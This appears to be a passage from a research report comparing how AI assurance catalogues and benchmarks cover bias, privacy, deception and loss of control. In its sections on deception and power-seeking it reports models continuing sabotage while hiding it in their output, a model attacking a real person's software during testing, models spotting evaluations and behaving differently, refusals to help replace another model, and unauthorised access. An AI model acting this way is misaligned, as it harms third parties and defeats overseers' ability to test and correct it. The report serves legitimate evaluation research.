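By the same standard, three dedicated fairness tests in twenty entries would be compatible with a true share of 4% to 34%. This range overlaps with the one for deception, so the twenty entries alone aren't enough to show that the catalogue has more fairness tests than deception tests. RAND's inventory gives better evidence that fairness tools are common, but it has no figure for deception.

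The twenty entries are the newest, though, not a random sample, and entries often arrive in groups. The OECD uploaded all twenty on seven dates, including five on 5 November. CREST and the AI Assurance Institute each account for two. We learn less about the rest of the catalogue from a second, related product by the same organisation than from an entry by another organisation.

The mix also changes within months. In late August 2026, the twenty entries on the front page included hosting platforms, the FlowMS water program and the energy rating scheme. None of them mentioned deception or power-seeking either. The closest was the Nova Premier entry, which mentioned automated AI research. In November, no entry mentioned such research, but seven dealt with AI agents or the tools that agents use.

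### Whether privacy is as prominent as fairness

There is less evidence that privacy dominates these lists than that bias does, though people often mention the two together. Gunashekar and colleagues give totals for fairness and accountability, then describe other subjects as "less prevalent". If they meant all other subjects, fewer than 74 of the 233 tools addressed privacy, which could be anything from a very small share to almost a third. In the later count by Papademas and colleagues, privacy was not among the three most common objectives of tools in the OECD catalogue.

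Counting tools by OECD principle wouldn't let us compare privacy with bias, because the principle on human-centred values and fairness covers both. The original principle on robustness, security and safety also includes privacy and bias among the risks to manage, so a tool for either problem could go under either principle, or both.

Tags are also unreliable for counting tools. The catalogue's entry for the OECD's *AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit* describes how to reduce the risks of processing personal data and comply with data-protection law. It has fourteen visible tags, including "data governance", "legal playbook" and "ai auditing", but not "privacy". A count of privacy tools based on that tag would miss this toolkit, even though it is almost entirely about privacy.

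In the November sample, six entries mention privacy and six mention fairness, but only one is dedicated to privacy, compared with three for fairness. The one dedicated to privacy is the Qatari checklist. In the others, privacy tends to be a secondary feature. For example, xsoft comply masks common personal data in the records it keeps, and the Agent Register records whether a system uses personal data. Across the whole catalogue, privacy could be a common feature but the main purpose of few tools, though a sample of twenty entries is too small to tell.

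### What broad headings hide

The "safety" label, where we would most expect to find alignment problems, covers several different ideas. In the MLCommons benchmark, a system is less safe if jailbreaks make it produce more content that violates safety standards. NIST's definition says an AI system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. An AI assistant that falsely reports that its software passed its tests may be safe by that definition until the faulty software endangers one of these.

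The label has a third sense in the OECD's entry for *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for developers of the most advanced AI. Under the framework, developers should identify risks, set measurable thresholds and plan measures such as containment, preferably before the final training run. They could apply this process to both deception and loss of control. But the entry's four tags are "ai risks", "ai risk management", "safety" and "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system fail), and the description doesn't specify which risks the framework covers. We therefore can't count it as a deception tool, though it may still help with deception.

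Relevant tools can also be listed under headings unrelated to safety. In its guidelines, the European Commission's expert group says under "respect for human autonomy" that AI systems should not unjustifiably deceive or manipulate people. It says under "transparency" that they should not present themselves to users as humans. A tool that checks whether a chatbot claims to be a person when asked would test one narrow kind of deception, but an annotator would reasonably label it "transparency".

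General-purpose software is harder still to count. The OECD's newer entry for Inspect describes a framework for measuring performance in areas that include "agentic tasks" and "behavior". It includes a sandbox (an isolated environment) for running untrusted code written by a model. A researcher could use Inspect to build a test for deception, but the number of entries stays the same however many tests people build with it.

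Some accountability tools might help with alignment problems that their descriptions never mention, if someone checks their records against what an AI system says or can do. xsoft comply records an AI system's tool use and links the records so that changes can be detected. If a coding assistant lied about running its tests, as in the earlier example, an auditor could compare its report with the log and find that no tests had run. The Agent Register could help with power-seeking because it lists the tools each agent has permission to use, and an assessor could compare that list with the agent's actual access.

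## The balance of risks in benchmarks and lists of safeguards

Loss of control is also a rare subject outside the government catalogues. Few questions in the benchmarks that AI companies commonly report concern it, and few large companies mention it in public. But these collections partly reflect what their compilers chose to include. Among safety benchmarks for AI agents, tests of autonomy and control are as common as tests of privacy.

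### What six well-known benchmarks test

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many benchmark questions test each of the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each one. The model could give a question several labels or none, from a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities.

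To check the labels, experts classified 597 of the questions by hand. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which is good for such a subjective task.

The table shows the three most common labels as a share of each benchmark's questions, calculated from the paper's counts.

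| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Hallucination | Unreliability | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 115,700 | 76.6% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 6.9% | 1.4% | 92.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83.0% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 35.8% | 73.3% | 0.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 0.3% |
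| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 93.4% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| **Average** | | | **61.6%** | **31.2%** | **17.2%** |

The averages add up to 110% because a question can have more than one label. In Humanity's Last Exam, for example, at least 48% of the questions must have both the hallucination and unreliability labels, since the two shares add up to 148%.

The averages also give every benchmark equal weight, so TruthfulQA counts as much as MMLU, which has nearly 150 times as many questions. If we count questions instead, bias moves from third place to second, with 56,249.

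Hallucination is the most common label partly because most of these questions have a right answer. Gemini labelled 88,648 MMLU questions as testing hallucination, but Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that most do so only incidentally. For example, a model may get a chemistry question wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

At the other end, no question tests whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research. Five test autonomy and 15 test power-seeking. Deception has 642 questions, but its label also covers manipulation and persuasion. Only three of these questions come from TruthfulQA, which fits the earlier distinction between getting a fact wrong and deceiving someone.

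### The loss-of-control questions

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four main risks. They found 844 questions relevant to loss of control, or 0.4% of the total:

- 813 on misalignment with human intent or values
- 15 on power-seeking
- 11 on self-reasoning, a model's ability to reason about itself
- 5 on autonomy

Even 0.4% overstates the coverage, because most of the misalignment questions come from philosophy exams in MMLU and test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer all of them correctly and still ignore a command to stop. Without the misalignment questions, 31 remain, or about one in 6,300.

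The labels on those 31 are also uncertain. Given how the researchers drew their sample of 597, we would expect it to include fewer than one of the 31. The agreement scores are therefore almost no evidence of how accurately Gemini labels power-seeking or autonomy.

There is reason to doubt the 15 power-seeking questions, all of which come from Humanity's Last Exam. In the paper's breakdown of propensities, the figures for that benchmark add up to 5,584, but the printed total is 3,717. The difference of 1,867 equals the 15 power-seeking questions plus 1,852 questions on a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways".

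The 1,852 figure is odd because it would mean that 74% of a very hard academic exam tests whether a model tends to cause harm, and because it is identical to the exam's figure for hallucination. An error in the labels or the table seems more likely than Prandi and colleagues' inference that the exam gives harmful use a high priority.

The paper's contrast between risks also depends on how the researchers grouped the Code's capabilities and propensities under its four main risks. The Code doesn't specify this grouping. The researchers put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2%, compared with 0.4% for loss of control. But the larger figure includes every question labelled hallucination or bias, so a chemistry question can count as a test of manipulation. If we count only the 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception, coverage falls to 0.3%, slightly below the figure for loss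 of control.

### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the result

None of the six benchmarks was designed to test loss of control. Four are general tests of knowledge or reasoning, BBQ tests for bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Some of the zeros therefore result from which benchmarks were selected. A fixed list of questions is also a poor test of whether an agent would switch off a log.

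The figure for bias depends on the selection just as much. The average across the six benchmarks is:

(92.7 + 7.1 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 6 = 17.2%

Without BBQ, it would be:

(7.1 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 5 = 2.1%

So the prominence of bias in this collection comes almost entirely from including one bias test.

Prandi and colleagues wanted to compare what the Code requires with the evidence companies commonly publish. So they reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find the benchmarks these companies report, then kept those that seemed relevant to the Code. They know that companies also commission specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo.

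They didn't apply this rule consistently, though. They included Humanity's Last Exam as an example of a newer test, although it appeared in none of the company documents. They left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that two of the companies reported, as many as reported BBQ. Including it would probably have raised the total for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities above 17 questions.

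The study supports the narrow conclusion that a regulator in 2025 who had only a model's scores on these benchmarks could not have told whether the model could evade oversight or copy itself. It doesn't support the paper's broader claim that "we lack any standardized method" for detecting such abilities, because the researchers didn't search for one.

### Coverage studies from 2026

A search for safety benchmarks gives a different balance. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test whether AI agents behave safely. They recorded the main risks each one covers:

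| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Interactions between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored data | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Instructions hidden in outside data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | 4 |
| Physical and wider environment | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

The autonomy and control category includes self-replication, power-seeking, resisting shutdown and deceiving overseers, so it covers most of the alignment problems that the catalogues seem to lack. None of the 40 is mainly about robustness, which is one of the three most common objectives in the OECD catalogue.

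This balance also depends on which tests the study included. Li and colleagues excluded tests in which a model only answers questions, giving BBQ as an example. Their study has no category for fairness, so we can't use it to determine whether bias tests are more common than autonomy tests.

The six benchmarks on autonomy and control are also less mature than their number suggests. All date from 2025 or 2026, and only one had been peer reviewed by early 2026. Three directly test what an agent is disposed to do, while the other three use outcomes or patterns of behaviour as indirect evidence of the risk. Li and colleagues themselves warn that the number of benchmarks for a risk often overstates how deeply those benchmarks test it.

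One of the six, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on self-replication. If Prandi and colleagues had added it as a seventh benchmark and Gemini had given every task the self-replication label, the average share for self-replication across the benchmarks would have risen from zero to 1/7, or 14.3%, and the average for bias would have fallen to 14.7%. Self-replication would still have made up only 0.04% of all the questions, so it would have looked neglected by that measure but nearly as prominent as bias by the average share.

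*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public dashboard of test results that uses 19 existing benchmarks to cover the Code's four main risks, including loss of control.

Broader reviews still find that safety benchmarks favour familiar problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and classified 170 (81%) as testing only known risks in predetermined ways, such as with bias templates or a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 looked for problems that researchers anticipate but don't yet understand well, and two could reveal problems nobody had foreseen. These categories are based on how well researchers understand a risk, so they don't show how many benchmarks test for deception. Once researchers have a standard set of deception tests, those could also count as testing a known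 risk.

Solanke (2026) reaches a similar view in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, based on a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks. The most visible benchmarks mostly cover risks that have long been easy to measure, while newer and more specialised ones cover several risks that matter in deployment. Solanke doesn't give totals by risk, but argues that the main problem is fragmentation rather than a shortage of benchmarks. For example, two benchmarks can each report a "safety score" that measures something different.

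The same catalogue classifies the GitHub repositories of 137 benchmarks (70%) as stale. Many benchmarks might therefore breach the OECD catalogue's two-year limit.

### A database of 831 safeguards

Benchmarks are only one kind of tool. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected safeguards of every kind, from whistleblower protection to watermarks. The team, based mainly at MIT, extracted 831 safeguards from 13 frameworks and sorted them into 23 categories. Testing and auditing was the largest, with 127. Data governance had 57. Model alignment had nine, from only five of the frameworks.

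Most of the frameworks concern the most capable AI systems, so indifference to alignment problems can't explain the nine. These frameworks include the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey about safety at companies trying to build human-level AI, and a draft of the EU's Code of Practice.

A better explanation is that the category is narrow. It covers technical methods for making models follow human values and intentions, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Other safeguards against loss of control belong elsewhere, as the examples in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* make clear:

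| Category | Safeguards | Example relevant to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | Evaluations of dangerous capabilities |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | Checks on how a model's capabilities change |
| Model safety engineering | 38 | Restrictions on capabilities |
| Safety decision frameworks | 31 | Conditions that trigger a pause in deployment |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | Emergency shutdown |
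| Model alignment | 9 | Checks that a model's values match people's |

Together these six categories contain 285 safeguards, or 34% of the total. Many of them have little to do with alignment problems, since the testing and auditing category also includes ordinary security tests. But the share of safeguards relevant to alignment could still be far above the 1% in the model alignment category.

The database can't show whether fairness gets more attention, because it has no category for fairness either. A bias audit and a test for deception would both count as testing and auditing. The team tried sorting the safeguards by risk, but could place more of them when it sorted by both the stage of an AI system's life and whether the safeguard targets the AI model or human behaviour. Seven of the 13 frameworks, which supplied 539 of the 831 safeguards, state which risks their safeguards address, so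 somebody could still count those 539 by risk.

The totals also depend on how finely each framework divides its advice. The OECD catalogue lists *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as one tool, while the MIT database includes 20 safeguards from it. Two government documents, one from NIST and one from DSIT, supplied 373 safeguards, or 45% of the database, so the database is not fully independent of governments, even though academics compiled it.

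As with catalogue entries, the counts don't necessarily reflect importance or use, a point that Saeri and colleagues make themselves.

### What large companies disclose

Some of the same researchers later studied the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Unmitigated?*). Of the 100 largest, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 26 loss of privacy. Four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception and self-replication, and two acknowledged misalignment.

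Most of these companies don't build general-purpose AI, which might explain the low figures, but the pattern was similar among the 13 that do. Eleven acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. This group is small and excludes several leading developers whose shares were not publicly traded when the researchers drew their sample. Those developers might well say more about misalignment.

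The companies' choices also didn't follow expert opinion on which risks are most severe. Saeri and colleagues compared the disclosures with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts and found no clear relationship (rank correlation −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). The experts put dangerous capabilities among the five most severe risks.

A company may acknowledge a risk without having a safeguard against it, or have a safeguard against a risk it doesn't mention. The researchers had hoped to match each company's safeguards to the risks they address. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one safeguard, but they rarely gave enough detail to show which risk it was for.

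## What it takes to turn a risk into a test

Tools for loss of control might be rare in these catalogues because loss of control is harder to test for than bias. We can judge that explanation by following four risks (bias, loss of privacy, deception and power-seeking) from the first concern about each one to a tool that other people can run.

### From a concern to a reusable tool

Nobody can observe fairness or deception directly, just as political scientists can't observe democracy directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a procedure from the social sciences for measuring such concepts. Their main example is a chatbot that demeans social groups. With a final step added for catalogues, the procedure looks like this:

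1. Agree on a definition. "Demeaning" can mean many things, so the developer narrows it to certain groups and certain patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
2. Find something observable, here the number of times each pattern occurs in a reply.
3. Get reference answers. People label sample replies, using guidelines with examples and counterexamples.
4. Collect test data that represent how people use the chatbot.
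5. Calculate a score, for example by adding up the counts.
6. Write portable code, so that others can repeat the test on a different chatbot.

Many researchers publish benchmarks without completing all of these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

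The definition alone can take a lot of expert work. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tested whether language models could help write one. In two case studies, AI assistance made the job more feasible but had clear limitations.

### Bias: an easy calculation and a hard choice

For hiring decisions, there has been a simple test since 1978, when American regulators adopted the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the rule treats this as a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose an employer selects 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men:

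0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

This is below 0.8, so the employer should investigate. The rule is only a screening guide for hiring, though some government tools misuse it. It is useful because the employer already has the data and nobody has to decide whether any single rejection was unfair.

Other common fairness criteria can give a different answer for the same decisions. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 30 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified. A hiring model selects 30 women, 24 of them qualified, and 50 men, 40 of them qualified.

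| Criterion | Women | Men | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants selected | 30% | 50% | No |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 24 of 30 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | Yes |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 24 of 30 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | Yes |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 6 of 70 (9%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | No |

The model looks fair by the two middle criteria and unfair by the others. Better programming can't fully remove the conflict, because the last three rows depend on each other. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* is the share of qualified applicants selected and *v* is the share of those selected who are qualified, then:

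share of unqualified applicants selected = *q* / (1 − *q*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *q* differs, the result must differ too, unless the model selects no unqualified applicants or nobody at all. Even a model that made no mistakes would select 30 women and 50 men, which fails the four-fifths rule. To select 40 of each, the employer would have to turn down at least ten qualified men and accept at least ten unqualified women. Software can calculate every row of the table, but somebody has to decide which row matters most and whether the employer's idea of "qualified" is fair.

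Chatbots are harder to test for bias than hiring models because they don't produce a column of decisions to compare. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points out that whether a reply is unfair depends on its context, and that metrics for the same bias can contradict each other.

### Privacy: a guarantee with a dial

Privacy has an unusually exact definition for one type of problem, which is that published statistics or a trained model might reveal something about a person in the data. A method *M* that includes some randomness is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results *S*:

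P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*)

Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where the parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. At ε = 0, nobody's data make any difference, so the results are perfectly private but useless. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise a probability by up to about 11%, and at ε = 1 they can multiply it by up to about 2.7.

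An old survey technique shows how this works. A company asks its staff whether they have ever cheated on their expenses. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on heads. If it lands on tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 0.75, and someone who hasn't, with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

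A manager who sees a "yes" therefore can't be sure that the person cheated, but can still estimate how many people did. If 40% of the staff say "yes" and *x* is the share who cheated, then 0.40 = 0.25 + 0.5*x*, which gives *x* = 30%.

Anyone can verify this guarantee from the method alone, without test data or reference answers, so it is easy to build into software. But the mathematics doesn't determine how small ε should be, and the guarantee covers only this kind of leak. An assistant that emails a patient's file to the wrong address has violated the patient's privacy even if its developer trained it with a very small ε.

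### Deception: why a false statement is not enough

A log can prove that a coding assistant's report is false, as in the earlier example of the skipped tests. But the assistant may not have been trying to deceive anyone. It may have misread the log, or it may end every report with the same positive sentence. *AI Deception* (2025) warns that hallucinations and failed tasks often make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive.

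*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper compares this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely.

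Besides the false statement, a tester therefore needs evidence that the model had the correct information and was using it, and that it made the statement because of the effect on the listener. For the coding assistant, the tester could change what the user already knows and see whether the false report changes too.

Both kinds of evidence can mislead. To get examples of deception, researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it, and then can't tell whether the model is deceiving or playing a part. Prompts can also change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one isn't necessarily a lie. Testing only for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, removes the need to know the model's aim, but researchers still have to know what it believes. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples confidently labelled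 as honest or deceptive, which they need to check whether a deception detector works, so the third step is missing.

The model's written reasoning can help show both what it believes and what it is aiming for. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models a half-finished task in which an earlier model had begun to sabotage research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning mentioned sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

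A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its output is better evidence of deception than a wrong answer. But the models in this test inherited the plan rather than making it themselves, and the institute considers the test less direct than one in which a model starts the sabotage. It found no sabotage in its more direct tests.

Asking a model what it believes isn't reliable either. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by a real person unconnected with the test. The model described the people involved as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access and edited the model's summary of its own work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the person was real and unconnected with the test.

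With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was outside the task, so a questionnaire would have given it a good score. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But the result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between the models' answers and their actions in just three models.

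### When a model recognises the test

A tester wants to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, so a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them can make the result almost worthless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tester would see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests:

(1 − 0.80) × 10% = 2%

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning, so the zero may mean very little.

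The testers had tried hard to make their simulation realistic, copying the tools and working patterns of a real coding assistant. This worked well on ordinary coding tasks. Even the best model picked out the simulated transcript from a pair only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On tasks that offered an opportunity for sabotage, the models could tell the difference, often because the situation was so sensitive. Better software may not solve that problem, since a test of dangerous behaviour needs a situation in which something is at stake.

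Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for this in the internal activity of six open models. In all six, at least one layer separated benchmark questions from real conversations, with a score above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it recognised a test. Benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in style, so the models may partly have been distinguishing between kinds of text.

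Models' ability to recognise tests has already stopped some assessments. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was in a test. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research, one of the best-known organisations that test for deception. The model was Claude Opus 4.6. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often.

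A model that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result, so testers can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the one they measure. Opus 5.5 may have attacked less in the reconstruction partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to go ahead.

### Power-seeking: long tasks and realistic surroundings

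In a test for power-seeking, the agent needs something to acquire beyond what its task requires, such as passwords, accounts, money or influence over people, and enough time to acquire it.

A short test can easily miss an agent taking access it doesn't need. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing this at each step of its work. The probability that it does so at least once is about 0.5% in a five-step task (1 − 0.999⁵) and about 39% in a 500-step task. Real agents probably don't have the same chance at every step. They may be more likely to take extra access when they get stuck, which is another reason to use long and difficult tasks.

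The test environment also has to respond believably. Souly and colleagues used a second AI model to play the users and the computer systems. In their scenarios, the tested model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. They varied the research goal, the method, whether the model was helping to change or replace itself, and whether it worked alone. A model that resisted being replaced could have sabotaged the work.

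The testers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader had flagged some cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms, mostly because the model had a reasonable explanation for a less than ideal choice. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to help, sometimes arguing that another model's self-preservation was worth keeping. Whether an open refusal counts as resisting correction depends on the definition chosen in the first step.

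Evidence about models' aims is also mixed. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 features of a situation affected unsanctioned behaviour by 23 models in 11 environments. Six features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing a goal, and six were not. The two groups had about the same effect, so an unsanctioned act is weak evidence that a model has a plan. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that Mythos Preview's worrying behaviour came from trying to finish the user's task, not from an unrelated hidden goal. But even if an agent takes extra access only to help its user, it still has more access than it needs.

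Tests before release can miss behaviours that appear later. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours appeared only after this review, partly because long tasks on a network are hard to test in a short time.

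Ethics also limits how realistic a test can be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including deception and self-preservation. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the experiment. The paper argues that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model would spread to other people's computers would put those computers at risk.

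Uuk and colleagues assessed models available up to mid-2025, and at least one of their judgements looks out of date. They considered it "weakly implausible" that models had situational awareness, which includes knowing when they are in a test. By 2026, models could recognise tests well enough that evaluators had to abandon or restrict their experiments.

### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

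Bias usually shows up as an average over many decisions, whereas a single act of deception or power-seeking can be serious. Testers may therefore need to find behaviour that is very rare. If a model does something once in 1,000 trials on average, the probability of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the tester needs:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

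*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

A 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour at least once requires 2,995 independent trials. UK AISI's newer sabotage tests used 297 scenarios. If each counted as one independent trial, the tests would have a 74% chance of missing such a behaviour, and finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Running each scenario ten times would help less than writing ten times as many scenarios, because runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results.

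If a model can recognise tests and hide the behaviour, the tester needs many more trials. Hiding it in four out of five tests lowers the visible rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, which raises the number of trials needed from 2,995 to about 15,000. Grading errors add to the work. Even if the model hid nothing, 2,995 trials would produce three real cases on average, while an automated grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts would add about 30 false alarms, and somebody would have to read them all.

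Some real incidents have been even rarer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other people's systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. The company later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

But the rate depends heavily on the situation. In the UK AISI test that led to the Mythos 5 investigation, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Testers can find bad behaviour faster by looking for situations that provoke it, but, as UK AISI acknowledges, the results then reveal little about how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

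### Is measurability the reason for the gap?

The four cases support the idea that tests for bias and privacy are more common because they are easier to build. The four-fifths rule only compares two percentages, while a power-seeking test may need a simulated company, thousands of runs and people to read the transcripts. But at least two other explanations fit some of the evidence better.

Bias research had a head start. The four-fifths rule is decades older than the catalogues, and Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI Risk Atlas* that IBM developed toolkits for fairness, privacy, explainability and resistance to attacks before generative AI became widespread. Early work also makes later tools easier to build, because developers can reuse its data. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and anyone who wants to test a language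 model for bias can start with the questions in BBQ. If the head start were the main explanation, the gap should narrow as deception tests accumulate.

The older toolkits also suit small classifiers, such as a model that approves loans. A bank can run such a classifier on an ordinary computer, test it on past decisions and publish the code. Someone who tests a frontier model for deception often needs the developer's permission to see its reasoning, as the GPT-5 result shows. This access problem would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of deception. The toolkits have less of an advantage with chatbots, since IBM's did not at first cover the risks specific to generative models.

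How easy a problem is to measure doesn't seem to fully explain whether it has tools in the catalogues. Researchers publish many benchmarks for concepts whose definitions are contested, so the lack of an agreed definition of deception can't be enough to keep tests for it out of the catalogues. Transparency and accountability are among the most common subjects in the counts of listed tools, although neither is easy to measure. Many accountability tools are checklists and record-keeping guides that don't measure an AI system's behaviour.

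The difficulty of measurement, together with the head start and the problem of access, is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of technical tests for deception and power-seeking. But the difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why there are also few procedural tools, since a company could use a checklist to review whether its agents' reports match their logs without proving what the agents believed.

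## Who requires and pays for assurance tools

A lack of demand could explain the missing checklists better than the difficulty of measurement. A bank that turns down loan applicants can face a discrimination claim, and a hospital that leaks patient records can face a fine, so both have a reason to pay for evidence that they took care. Few organisations have a comparable legal reason to check whether their AI agents report their work truthfully. Loss of control mainly concerns a few frontier developers, and the main laws on it have applied only since August 2025.

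### Many buyers for bias and privacy tools

Discrimination law applies to an employer whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Britain's Equality Act 2010 weren't written with AI in mind, but under both, a hiring practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. An employer therefore needs to know each group's selection rate, which a simple bias tool calculates.

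Data-protection law creates a similar need. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to assess risks before they process personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Much of the work is paperwork, which may be why the catalogues so often list privacy as one feature of a compliance tool.

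New York City has gone further and requires a specific test. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, which was 0.6 for the employer in the earlier example.

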